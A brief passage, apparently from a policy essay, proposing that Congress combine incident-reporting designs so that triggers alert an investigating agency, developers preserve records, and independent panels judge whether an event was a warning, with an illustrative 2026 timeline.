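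Congress could combine the designs. Triggers would alert an investigating agency and require the developer to preserve its records, and the agency would publish the facts and causes as it established them. Two or more independent panels with full access to the agency's evidence would then judge whether the event was a warning. In 2026, this might have produced a private alert in May or June, an official account of the facts on 22 July and a graded warning in September.
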